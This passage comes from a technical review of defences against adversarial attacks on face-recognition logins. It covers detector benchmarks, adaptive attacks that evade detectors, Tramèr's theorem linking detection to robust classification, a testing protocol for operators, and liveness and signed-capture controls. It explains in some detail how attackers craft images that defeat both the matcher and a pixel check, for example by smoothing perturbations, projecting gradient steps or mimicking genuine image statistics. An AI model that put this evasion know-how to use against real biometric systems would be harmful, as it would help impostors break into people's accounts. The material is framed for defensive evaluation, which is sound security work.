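Some early detectors for face images used the matcher's internal features instead of pixel statistics. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's features at each layer of the matcher were from the average for genuine faces. A support vector machine trained on 10,000 genuine and 10,000 distorted faces then classified the image from these distances. The distortions were black grid lines, large errors in random pixels, and black shapes over the forehead, eyes or beard area.

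With the VGG-Face matcher, the detector's accuracy was at least 99.7% on one new collection of photographs, but only 84% to 87% on another. The distortions were the same kinds as in training, so the drop came from the photographs. Goswami and colleagues found that very bright or dark lighting caused false rejections, and the second collection had more photographs with such lighting. A pixel check would probably have the same problem.

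Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, trained a detector of this type on attacks that make a network assign the wrong name to a face. To see whether it could recognize attacks with a different aim, they tested it on attacks that move the face's features toward another person's, which is what an impostor at a login needs to do.

When each pixel could change by at most 5 levels, the attacks on features raised the share of mismatched pairs above the match threshold from 4% to 93%. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, which tries to change the assigned name, only 35% of the pairs ended up above the threshold. A study that tests a detector only on attacks that try to change the name may therefore be using many images that a login would refuse anyway.

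The best detector had an AUC of 0.98 on unseen attacks meant to match a particular person, but only 0.70 on those that could match anyone else. Massoli and colleagues suggest that an attack without a particular target stops at the nearest wrong identity, which keeps the image's features closer to normal. The higher score is encouraging for logins, where an impostor usually has to match one account. But the detector measured distances to images of 500 known people, and Deb and colleagues object that such detectors have worked only with a small, fixed group of people. When they retested versions of this detector trained on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, the versions scored 50% on warped faces and SemanticAdv, the same as guessing.

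### Training on artificial attacks

Training a detector on a wider range of artificial changes can help it catch unfamiliar attacks. FaceGuard uses a neural network to generate these changes. The generator keeps producing new perturbations that defeat a face matcher, while a detector learns to distinguish the altered images from genuine faces. A term in the generator's training objective rewards variety, so that the detector doesn't learn to recognize just a few patterns.

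On LFW, FaceGuard wrongly rejected 28 of 9,164 genuine photographs (0.3%) and missed 46 of 54,984 attacked ones, though it was not trained on any of the six attacks. Warped faces made up 44 of the 46 misses. The false alarms tended to be faces turned far to one side, which are common at an unattended door. At a rate of 0.3%, the detector would reject about 3,000 of every million genuine logins.

In 2023, Wang, Xian and colleagues showed in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* why a detector's training data needs some variety. They trained ordinary networks on one attack at a time, with a budget of 5 levels. The network trained on PGD detected 99.4% of FGSM images but only 6.8% of images from TIM, an attack that smooths its gradients so that neighboring pixels tend to change together. The four networks trained on gradient attacks detected no images from Adv-Makeup,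 which uses a generative network to add adversarial makeup.

Their own detector needs no attack images. It learns to distinguish genuine faces from copies with three kinds of artificial change:

- random noise that is independent at each pixel
- random noise that is the same across small blocks
- faint patches of color near the eyes, nose and mouth

The detector examines a grid of 49 regions and uses the most suspicious one, so a small patch of makeup can be enough for a rejection. The next table gives the AUC for each kind of change alone and for the full system. TIPIM is an attack that makes hard-to-see changes to photographs to protect people's identities, and AMT-GAN transfers makeup from another picture.

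| Training changes | FGSM | TIM | TIPIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 0.996 | 0.645 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.501 |
| Blocks | 0.814 | 0.989 | 0.817 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| Color patches | 0.655 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Full system | 0.997 | 0.962 | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.897 |

Training on independent noise prepares the detector for FGSM, and training on block noise prepares it for TIM. Training uses no real attacks, but the detector's success depends on whether its designers anticipated the structure of the changes an attack makes. Success in choosing pixel statistics also depends on anticipating that structure.

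Wang and colleagues report that attacks with a budget of 5 levels succeeded less than 1% of the time. A successful attack would usually need larger changes, which should be easier to detect. But they also found that the detector didn't transfer well to other kinds of images, so results on celebrity photographs may not hold for images from a phone's camera.

A follow-up from the same group starts from a real attack and varies it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, trained their detector as follows:

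1. They applied FGSM to 1,000 images and subtracted the originals, leaving only the perturbations.
2. They calculated the average perturbation and how the changes to different pixels vary together.
3. For each training batch, they altered these figures slightly and drew new random noise from the result.
4. They kept only the noise in prominent, detailed areas and added it to half of the genuine images.
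5. A network learned to tell the two halves apart.

The idea is that the noise from different attacks has similar distributions, so enough variations on one attack will cover the others. The paper's proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the average and spread of a new attack's noise are close to those of known attacks. A defender can't know in advance whether this is true, so the test results are better evidence than the proof.

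On face images, the AUC was 0.989 for TIPIM, 0.976 for Adv-Makeup and 0.922 for AMT-GAN, all slightly higher than with the 2023 method. The AUC was above 0.999 for adversarial stickers, glasses and masks. The paper calls these attacks physical, but the researchers used software to add them to existing LFW photographs. A sticker added this way has no camera noise of its own and may have unnaturally sharp edges, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a real sticker in front of a camera.

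If the scores of genuine and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.922 catches only about 37% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. A detector with an AUC of 0.989 catches about 82% under the same conditions.

### A pretrained detector and the TIPIM attack

Another way to detect unfamiliar attacks is to start from a network already trained on many ordinary images. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They kept most of CLIP fixed and trained only about 0.6 million parameters, compared with 11 million for an ordinary network. Using celebrity faces, they trained the detector on one gradient attack at a time and tested it on eight.

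The detector trained on FGSM was 99.5% to 99.9% accurate on five other gradient attacks and 98.4% accurate on TIM, all with a budget of 5 levels. The ordinary network that Wang and colleagues trained on FGSM in 2023 detected only 49.2% of TIM images with the same budget. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

TIPIM was harder to detect, and detectors trained on FGSM, PGD or three similar attacks had a macro-F1 of 84% to 89% on it. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its images that the detector finds with the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for genuine and attacked images, so both classes count equally, however many images each has.

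The macro-F1 of 84% makes the FGSM-trained detector's result on TIPIM look worse than it was, since its accuracy was 94.5%. Both scores are possible only if the classes were very uneven, and the published scores fit a test set in which about 7% of images were genuine. The detector must then have mislabeled about 6% of TIPIM images as genuine, which greatly lowered the score for the small genuine class.

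The gap nearly disappeared with a budget of 10 levels, where macro-F1 on TIPIM was about 99%. TIPIM is a digital attack that changes the image file, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to differences between physical and digital perturbations. A better explanation is that TIPIM's changes have a different structure, which is harder to recognize when the changes are small. All eight attacks calculate perturbations from gradients, so high scores across them don't show that the detector would recognize a face swap, a mask or a replay.

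### New methods and new types of attack

*Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers this wider range with a much larger dataset, UniAttackData+, which has 697,347 videos of 2,875 people. It includes 14 kinds of presentation attack and 40 kinds of digital attack, including adversarial examples, face swaps and generated faces. Every person appears in both genuine and attack videos, so a detector can't do well just by recognizing the person.

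The researchers compared detectors in three tests. The easiest used the same attack methods as the training data, but on different people. Another used new methods of the same types of attack. For example, they trained detectors on seven face-swap programs and tested them on four others. In the hardest test, they trained the detectors on prints, screens, edited faces and adversarial examples, then tested them on three-dimensional masks and newly generated faces. The table gives the average classification error rate (ACER) for five trained detectors.

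| Detector | Familiar attacks | New methods | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPTune, the researchers' own | 7.31% | 14.26% | 25.68% |
| CDCN++ | 12.77% | 15.23% | 37.55% |
| CFPL-FAS | 13.93% | 16.10% | 29.60% |
| FA³-CLIP | 8.26% | 35.81% | 44.44% |
| CLIP, image network only | 9.36% | 28.77% | 49.87% |

Every detector did worse on new attack methods than on familiar attacks, and worse still on new attack types. HiPTune also builds on CLIP, but organizes what it learns about attacks from broad categories down to narrow ones. At the threshold where it refuses genuine users as often as it accepts attacks, it would refuse nearly 15% of genuine users in the test on new methods and 26% in the test on new types. These rates are far too high for a check that refuses logins on its own.

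FA³-CLIP is particularly relevant to pixel statistics because it combines ordinary image features with frequency features. It came second on familiar attacks, but its error rate was more than four times as high on new attack methods. Adding frequency features was not enough to make this trained detector reliable on them, although the result doesn't isolate the features' effect.

Detectors can look much better on smaller datasets. On an earlier dataset with 14 attack types, HiPTune's ACER was 0.33% for familiar attacks and 10.38% for unseen types. When Liu and colleagues trained it on four public datasets and tested it on five others, its equal error rate ranged from 4% to 25%. A single average for "unseen" attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows how much the attacks, cameras and people differed from those in the training data.

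### Morphs

Morph detectors also do worse on images made with unfamiliar software. NIST tests these detectors in its FATE MORPH program and published guidance on using them in August 2025. According to the guidance, the best single-photograph detectors can find up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they were trained on morphs made with the same software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40%.

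Detectors that compare the suspected morph with a trusted photograph of the person are more consistent. They can check for a mismatch in identity as well as traces of editing. NIST reports that the best of them detect 72% to 90% of morphs across different morphing programs.

These results are for whole detectors, so they don't show how much sensor noise or frequency statistics contribute. Sensor noise is also harder to use at enrollment because the service often doesn't know which camera took the photograph. If a genuine photograph's noise has a correlation of 0.10 with its camera's stable pattern, blending the photograph equally with one from another camera lowers the correlation to about 0.07, because blending weakens the pattern more than it weakens the total noise. Aligning the two faces usually lowers the correlation much further. Without a reference pattern for the camera, a service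 can't measure this drop and can only look for weak or uneven noise within the photograph.

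## Testing the check against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks computed against the matcher alone. An attacker who learns about the check can change the image to pass both the matcher and the check. This is called an adaptive attack, and detectors usually do much worse against it.

### Three levels of knowledge

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge.

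| Attacker | What they know |
|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector exists |
| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything about the detector, including its parameters |

Testing starts with a strong zero-knowledge attack, in which the attacker is unaware of the detector. A detector that fails this test will fail the others too. If it passes, the next test uses an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector. If that attacker also fails, so will one who knows less. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the unaware attacker fails and the fully informed one succeeds.

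An attacker with limited knowledge of a pixel-distribution check might know that it measures color and differences between neighboring pixels, but not know the reference set or the threshold. They could estimate both by photographing a few hundred faces with the same model of phone.

### One more quantity to optimize

An attack on the matcher alone looks for a small change that raises the similarity above the match threshold. An informed attacker adds a second condition and looks for an image *x′* that minimizes

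‖x′ − x‖² + c · (m(x′) + q(x′))

The first term is the size of the change from the original image *x*. The term m(x′) is how far the similarity falls below the match threshold, or zero if the image passes. The term q(x′) is how far the check's statistic exceeds the rejection threshold, or zero if the check accepts the image. The constant *c* weights these two terms against the size of the change. The attacker then follows the gradient of the whole expression, as in an ordinary attack.

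In the earlier example with invented gradients, changing all 37,632 pixel values by one level in the direction that helps the attacker raises the similarity by about 0.19, so an attacker who needs to raise it by 0.30 has to change each value by about 1.6 levels. If the changes to neighboring pixels are independent, the standard deviation of the differences between neighboring pixels rises from 2.0 to 3.0 levels, and a check with a threshold of 2.93 rejects the image.

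The informed attacker uses smoother changes. Suppose neighboring changes have a correlation of 0.75, and each level of smooth change is only 60% as effective against the matcher. The attacker needs about 2.7 levels, but the standard deviation rises only to about 2.8, so the check accepts the image. The attacker has to change the pixels by two thirds more because of the check, but the change is still hard to see.

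Adding a few more statistics may not help much. Ten statistics impose only ten conditions on an image with 37,632 values, so the attacker still has much freedom to change it. Matchers are also trained to ignore differences in lighting and noise, so an attacker can often correct the statistics without losing much similarity.

Weighting the two conditions is difficult for the attacker in practice, because if one dominates, the attack may never satisfy the other. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoided this by working on one condition at a time and removing from each step the part that would affect the other. For example, if the best step for fooling the matcher changes two pixels by 3 and 1, and the check's score depends only on the second pixel, the attacker changes the first by 3 and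 leaves the second alone. The method reduced the accuracy of four leading detection defenses to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacks.

Defenders can respond by training the detector on adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes this as a game in which the attacker changes the image to increase the detector's error and the defender changes the detector's parameters to reduce it. A check built only from genuine images cannot be trained this way, so its operator can only change the statistics, how they are combined, or the threshold.

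### What happened to published detectors

Grosse and colleagues proposed a detector that adds an output class for adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it for handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an attacker unaware of it. A similar detector, a separate network trained to distinguish genuine images from attacked ones, caught 98%. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors evaded both every time. Against the first, the average size of the change to the image rose from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

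Withholding the detector's parameters from the attacker made little difference. Carlini and Wagner gave half the training data to the attacker and half to the defender, and each trained a version of the extra-class model. Attacks built on the attacker's version worked on the defender's 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than in the same test without a detector.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which measures only the last principal components, also failed. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks could succeed by changing only the earlier components, even on images of digits, where blank borders had helped the detector.

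The most resistant detector used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the classifier. The detector runs the classifier many times on the same image and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They then looked for images that the classifier would get wrong whichever parts were switched off, and these evaded the detector 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was.

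### The defeat of PixelDefend

PixelDefend is a clearer example of a defense that looked strong because the attack on it was weak. It cleans an image with a generative model before classification, and Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 levels. They considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the cleaning works through the image pixel by pixel, so calculating a gradient through it takes a lot of computation and the gradient shrinks almost to zero.

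Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided calculating the gradient of the cleaning step. If *g* is the cleaning step and *f* the classifier, the system computes f(g(x)). Cleaning changes an image only slightly, so the attacker can assume that a small change in *x* causes the same change in g(x). The attacker runs the real cleaning step, calculates the classifier's gradient for the cleaned image, and applies it to the original image. Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps. It reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

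Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend's cleaning, not its p-value test, so their result doesn't directly measure how well the test detects informed attacks. But the same method is useful against pixel statistics. Suppose a check counts the pixels with a value of 250 or more. Raising a pixel from 240 to 241 doesn't change the count, so the gradient is zero and can't guide an ordinary gradient attack. An attacker can replace the count with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, then use the real count to test whether the image passes. Histograms, ranks and rounding cause the same problem, so an ordinary gradient attack may fail against them even if the check is easy to evade.

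PixelDefend was one of several defenses that failed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients being missing, random or unstable. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

### Matching the statistics of genuine images

Some attacks make an image's statistics resemble those of genuine images, rather than targeting a particular detector's score. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) used such an attack against a test that adds noise to an image and examines how the classifier's output scores change. The test had caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false alarm rate, but it caught about 2% when the attack images' output scores mimicked those of genuine images.

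*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) describes a general attack that reduces the statistical distance between adversarial and genuine images. It does this in every layer of the network at once, because images that look normal in one layer may look unusual in another. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), the attack evaded four detectors for adversarial examples, two for changes in a dataset, and one for inputs unlike the training data. The attacker doesn't need a separate method for each detector, so keeping the choice of statistic secret may give less protection than it seems.

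The closest work to a pixel check on faces is by Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*. They started with generated and altered faces and applied three ordinary-looking changes:

- uneven exposure, which adds the very bright and very dark pixels that some generators fail to produce
- blur of varying strength, which reduces excess high-frequency energy
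- faint noise, which hides regular patterns in the frequency spectrum

The attack adjusts all three to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a detector's features for fake faces and for real ones. Batch tests use the same distance to find attacks. Hou and colleagues report that the attack was effective against four pixel-based detectors and two frequency-based ones, including when the attacker had no access to the target detector.

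These detectors only checked whether a face was real, so the attack didn't have to preserve anyone's identity. At a login, the altered face would also have to match the enrolled person. This probably restricts the attack only mildly, because good matchers tolerate moderate changes in exposure, blur and noise.

Zhou and colleagues describe their 2026 batch test, USAD, as robust to a well-designed adaptive attack. The evidence is better than for most detectors, but it covers only batches made up entirely of attack images. In the adaptive PGD test, with a budget of 4 levels, USAD lost much of its power only in the smallest batches. The part of USAD that measures how features respond to noise held up better than the part that measures their spread. When each was used alone on batches of 50 images, the first detected 91% of batches and the second detected 61%.

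Zhou and colleagues also adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the single-image detector trained on variations of one attack's perturbations. That detector caught nothing, while USAD caught 45% of batches. The comparison favors USAD because it judged 50 images at a time. The attack was also far from the strongest possible, since it used a fixed weight for evading the detector and the average change was only 0.072, or about 0.3 levels per pixel value if the scale runs from 0 to 1. An attacker willing to make larger changes might have evaded USAD more often.

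### Why robust detection is so hard

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size ε could be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. A claim that a detector is robust therefore implies that a robust classifier is possible, and researchers have a better idea of how robust classifiers can be.

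The theorem treats the classifier and its check as one system that either answers or rejects the image. The system is robust on an image *x* at distance ε if it answers correctly on *x* and, for every image within ε of *x*, either answers correctly or rejects the image. Suppose the system either rejects or gets wrong a share α of unaltered images, and fails to be robust at distance ε on a share β. Then there is a classifier that never rejects, is wrong on at most a share α of unaltered images, and fails to be robust at distance ε/2 on at most a share β.

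The classifier works as follows on an image x̂, which may have been altered:

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives an answer, use it.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it doesn't reject, and use the answer for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To prove that this works, take an image *x* on which the original system is robust at distance ε, and let x̂ be any image within ε/2 of *x*. If the system gives an answer for x̂, the answer is correct, because x̂ is also within ε of *x*. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because *x* is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system doesn't reject *x*. Let x′ be the image that the search finds. By the triangle inequality,

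d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The original system didn't reject x′, and x′ is within ε of *x*, so the system's answer for x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore right for every x̂ within ε/2 of *x*. It can fail only on images where the original system was not robust, which make up at most a fraction β. On unaltered images, it is correct whenever the original system is, so its error rate is at most α.

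The search makes this classifier too slow to use. With ε/2 equal to 4 levels, each of the 37,632 pixel values in a face crop can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10³⁵⁹⁰⁰ images to search. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the slow classifier needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. He also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε.

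Tramèr then compared the claims for 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers of the time. The claims for 12 of the detectors implied a robust classifier far better than any that existed. The table shows four of the detectors, with accuracy defined as the share of images on which the system is robust.

| Detector | Images | ε in levels | Accuracy implied by the detection claim | Best classifier at ε/2 |
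|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | Digits | 128 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Last principal components | ImageNet | 10 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance on network features | CIFAR-10 | 20 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Output scores under added noise | CIFAR-10 | 8 | At least 66% | 79% |

The claims were implausible mainly because most of the researchers had tested a few fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack. The last detector in the table was one of the two with plausible claims, but its detection rate still fell to about 2% against mimicry.

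The comparison is more reliable for defenses with a mathematical guarantee. One such classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel could change by up to 4 levels, and one such detector was robust on 37% at up to 8 levels, almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

### Applying the theorem to "same person or not"

Face verification has only two answers, "same person" and "different person," and the theorem applies when the enrolled embedding is held fixed. If a matcher and check together are robust at 8 levels, then a slow matcher without a check could be robust at 4 levels, both to impersonation and to changes that make it reject the right person.

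The connection is simpler for impersonation alone, because a login refuses access both when the check rejects an image and when the matcher finds a different person. The matcher and check together are therefore already a classifier that accepts or refuses, with no search needed. Claiming that the check stops every impersonation within 8 levels is the same as claiming that the combined system is a matcher robust to impersonation at 8 levels, and it deserves the same skepticism. The combined system can still reject genuine users whose images have changed slightly. The theorem guarantees a matcher that accepts them too, but only at half the distance.

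The theorem concerns the worst image within a given distance, so it doesn't rule out a check that catches most attackers who don't adapt to it. Such a check is useful against someone using a downloaded tool, who may not know that the check exists.

The theorem also covers only attacks with a limit on distance, and a generated face or a stolen recording of the enrolled person may be far from any photograph of the attacker. It doesn't cover printed glasses and other patches either, because researchers usually measure a patch by the size of the connected area it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, an attacker could change 100 pixels on the forehead and then 100 on the chin. Each change fits in a small patch, but a single patch covering both would have to stretch from forehead to chin and could be much larger than 200 pixels.

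### Whether the check raises the attacker's cost

A check that an expert can evade may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder. Grosse and colleagues made this argument for their own detector and reported that evading it required changes more than 150% larger. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack needed changes only about 10% larger. The table gives their measurements of informed attacks as the typical change per pixel value.

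| Detector | Images | Change without the detector | Change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class | Digits | 19 levels | 21 levels |
| Separate network | Digits | 19 levels | 21 levels |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.8 levels | 1.0 levels |
| Kernel density of features | Digits | 19 levels | 35 levels |
| Dropout | Digits | 19 levels | 34 levels |
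| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | About 1 level | 5 levels |

Attackers who know about a detector have to change the image more to evade it, but mostly not by much. On digits, the two best detectors forced pixel changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On color photographs, which are more like faces, the changes remained invisible even when the dropout detector made them five times as large, and the kernel density method didn't work at all.

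A larger change should be easier for a pixel check to detect, even if people can't see it. If every value moves up or down by 5 levels independently, the standard deviation of neighbor differences rises from 2.0 to 7.3. A more robust matcher, which takes a larger change to fool, and a pixel check might therefore reinforce each other. But this needs testing, because Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained on attacks made it no more robust than the training alone.

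Making an attack take more computing time gives only weak protection. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. An attacker who needs a single image to get into a bank account can easily wait.

Limiting what an attacker knows may protect the system more, but the results for attackers with limited knowledge are discouraging. For the kernel density detector, an attacker with a separate sample of only 5% of the training data succeeded without making larger changes. For the network that reads inner layers, 84% of attacks on digits transferred between two separately trained detectors, and 98% did when the changes were 28% larger. These attackers knew what kind of detector they faced. An attacker who doesn't know which statistics the system measures has a harder task, but a former employee or a product manual could reveal them.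 An operator can benefit from keeping the statistics secret but shouldn't count that secrecy as part of the measured security.

### A test protocol

A useful test measures how often an impostor passes both the matcher and the check. The steps below are for operators testing their own systems.

1. **State the claim before testing.** It should specify the route of attack, the limit on changes, the attacker's knowledge and both error rates. For example: "An attacker who injects an image, changes each value by at most 8 levels, and knows every statistic and threshold gets in at most 5% of the time, while the check refuses 0.1% of genuine users."

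2. **Start with a strong attack on the matcher alone.** It should take many steps, because detectors that catch FGSM often miss stronger attacks. The detector that read a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Count only images that the matcher accepts.

3. **Attack the matcher and check together.** Give the attacker the statistics, the reference set and the thresholds. Use smooth approximations for counts and ranks, average over any randomness in the system, and try several weights as well as the method that works on one condition at a time. If any attempt succeeds for an image, count the image as a success for the attacker. If three attacks each pass with a different 10% of images, the system's failure rate is 30%.

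4. **Look for signs that the attack is broken.** Kaya and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks are often poorly designed and make detectors look better than they are. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, shown in the next table with invented examples.

5. **Repeat the test with less knowledge.** Build a second check from different people's images, prepare attacks against it, and submit them to the real one. The difference from step 3 shows how much the attacker's ignorance of the reference set is worth.

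6. **Send every image through the real input path.** Include the system's own rounding, resizing and compression, and let the attacker prepare for them. Test presentation attacks separately with a real camera, because a digital budget doesn't describe them.

7. **Report success at several budgets, with and without the check.** If 90% of attacks pass the unprotected matcher at 2 levels, and the attacker needs 3 levels for the same success with the check, the check has raised the required change by half. Publishing the code lets others try stronger attacks.

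| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack | FGSM passes 30% of the time and PGD 10% |
| An attack without the system's parameters does better than one with them | Images prepared on a substitute pass more often |
| Success stays below 100% with no limit on changes | The attacker may submit any image at all, and still fails |
| Random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails | One of 100,000 random changes passes |
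| A larger budget doesn't help | Success is 20% at 4 levels and 20% at 16 |

If none of 300 independent attempts is accepted, the true success rate of that attack could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A better attack could succeed much more often, and repeating the first attack would not reveal that.

Using a ready-made test set avoids much of this work when testing the matcher. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) introduces RobFace, a set of 26,336 altered face samples in eight categories. Two categories limit the size of the pixel changes, and the other six cover glasses, face masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. Zhang and Sun generated many altered images for each category, then selected those that best reproduced the results of full PGD attacks on five matchers.

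Across nine matchers, including those five, the correlation between RobFace scores and PGD results ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other categories. The tests ran about 200 times faster than full attacks and needed only the matcher's decisions, so an operator can use them on a closed commercial product.

RobFace can't replace the informed attack in step 3, because its images are fixed in advance and none was made to evade a particular check. Its score also counts any wrong decision by the matcher, so it doesn't separate impersonation from failures to recognize the right person. An operator can run a pixel check on the images, but the check may reject them just because they were made from photographs in public collections and not taken by the login camera. Running the unaltered originals through the check as well would show how much of the detection rate comes from this difference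 in source.

A vendor can also train on the test. When Zhang and Sun fine-tuned one matcher on the public set, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.52 on a new set made with a different random seed. Much of the improvement was specific to the public set, so a buyer should generate a private version of the set before comparing products. RobFace is quick enough to repeat after every matcher update, but any change to the check's statistics or thresholds requires a new test against an attacker who knows the check.

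## What to run alongside the check, and what to do after a rejection

There is little for a pixel check to measure in prints, stolen recordings and very small computed changes. Other controls have to stop these attacks, and each of them has gaps too.

| What the pixel check is likely to miss | Control that addresses it | What that control doesn't address |
|---|---|---|
| A print, screen, mask or reflection in front of the camera | Liveness detection, a second sensor | Injected video |
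| An injected recording or carefully prepared fake | Verified capture, injection detection | A false face shown to the genuine camera |
| A computed change of 1 or 2 levels | A matcher trained on adversarial examples | Larger changes, generated faces |
| Repeated attempts with slightly different images | Attempt limits, hidden scores | An attack that works the first time |

### Liveness detection and a second sensor

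Active liveness detection asks the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive liveness detection works on an ordinary capture. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested both kinds. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an early trial involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, but one system had an error rate of 88%.

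Results also varied in a later trial, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Three of six active systems kept the share of accepted attacks within DHS's limit, but only one of 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused less than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per transaction. Another active system accepted no attacks but refused about 6% of genuine users.

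Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature" in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved*. The RIVR results support this for a few products but not for the whole market, so an operator needs results for the particular product.

A pixel check adds little to a good liveness detector against prints and screens. If the detector accepts 3.3% of these attacks and the pixel check catches a fifth of those, 2.6% still get past both. If the detector refuses 4.8% of genuine users and the check independently refuses 1%, together they refuse about 5.8%. The check is more useful against injected images, which a liveness detector may accept.

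A second sensor helps because the attacker has to fool both sensors at once. The Red Bleed infrared replay, for example, never worked when Windows Hello also required a face in the color camera's image. That was one attack on one product, and large trials often leave out extra hardware. NIST (2023) tested only software that used ordinary two-dimensional images, so its results don't measure how much a second sensor adds.

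### Verifying where the image came from

Better liveness detection gives attackers a reason to switch to injection. According to slides published by NIST, the best liveness detectors easily recognize a screen held up to the camera. Sending the video directly into the system avoids the screen and loses little or no image quality. Panelists in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* agreed that neither liveness detection nor deepfake detection stops injection attacks, and that operators have to protect the whole capture process.

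The strongest protection is a cryptographic signature made close to the sensor:

1. The server sends the device a random number that is valid for one login.
2. Protected hardware in or near the camera signs the frames together with this number, using a secret key.
3. The server verifies the signature before it runs the pixel check or the matcher.

Changing a single pixel after step 2 invalidates the signature, and an old recording fails because it was signed with a different number. But the frames are vulnerable until the hardware signs them. If an ordinary app does the signing, a virtual camera can feed it prepared frames, which it will sign as if they were genuine. A genuine camera pointed at a mask also produces a valid signature, so the system still needs liveness detection.

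Many devices can't sign frames in the camera, particularly when users log in through a web browser. DHS was concerned enough about this to seek technology for verified video calls. It noted that platforms such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams let a user substitute a virtual camera without the other participants knowing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

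Injection detection is the usual alternative. It looks for virtual cameras, altered app code, emulators (software that imitates a phone) and rooted phones (phones with the operating system's restrictions removed). Attackers try to hide all of these. The Biometrics Institute's *Concepts and Solutions Report* (2026) therefore recommends combining liveness detection with capture integrity, signals other than the image, and random challenges. For example, a phone's motion sensor should register the same small movements that shift the background in the video. A random request to turn the head defeats a simple recording, but a live face swap can follow it.

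### A matcher trained on adversarial examples

Adversarial training makes the matcher itself harder to fool. At each step of training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the training images, then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that it still gives the right answer:

minimize over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε

Here δ is the perturbation, *y* is the person's true identity and *L* measures the network's error. The maximum represents the attacker's best perturbation within the budget, which PGD only approximates.

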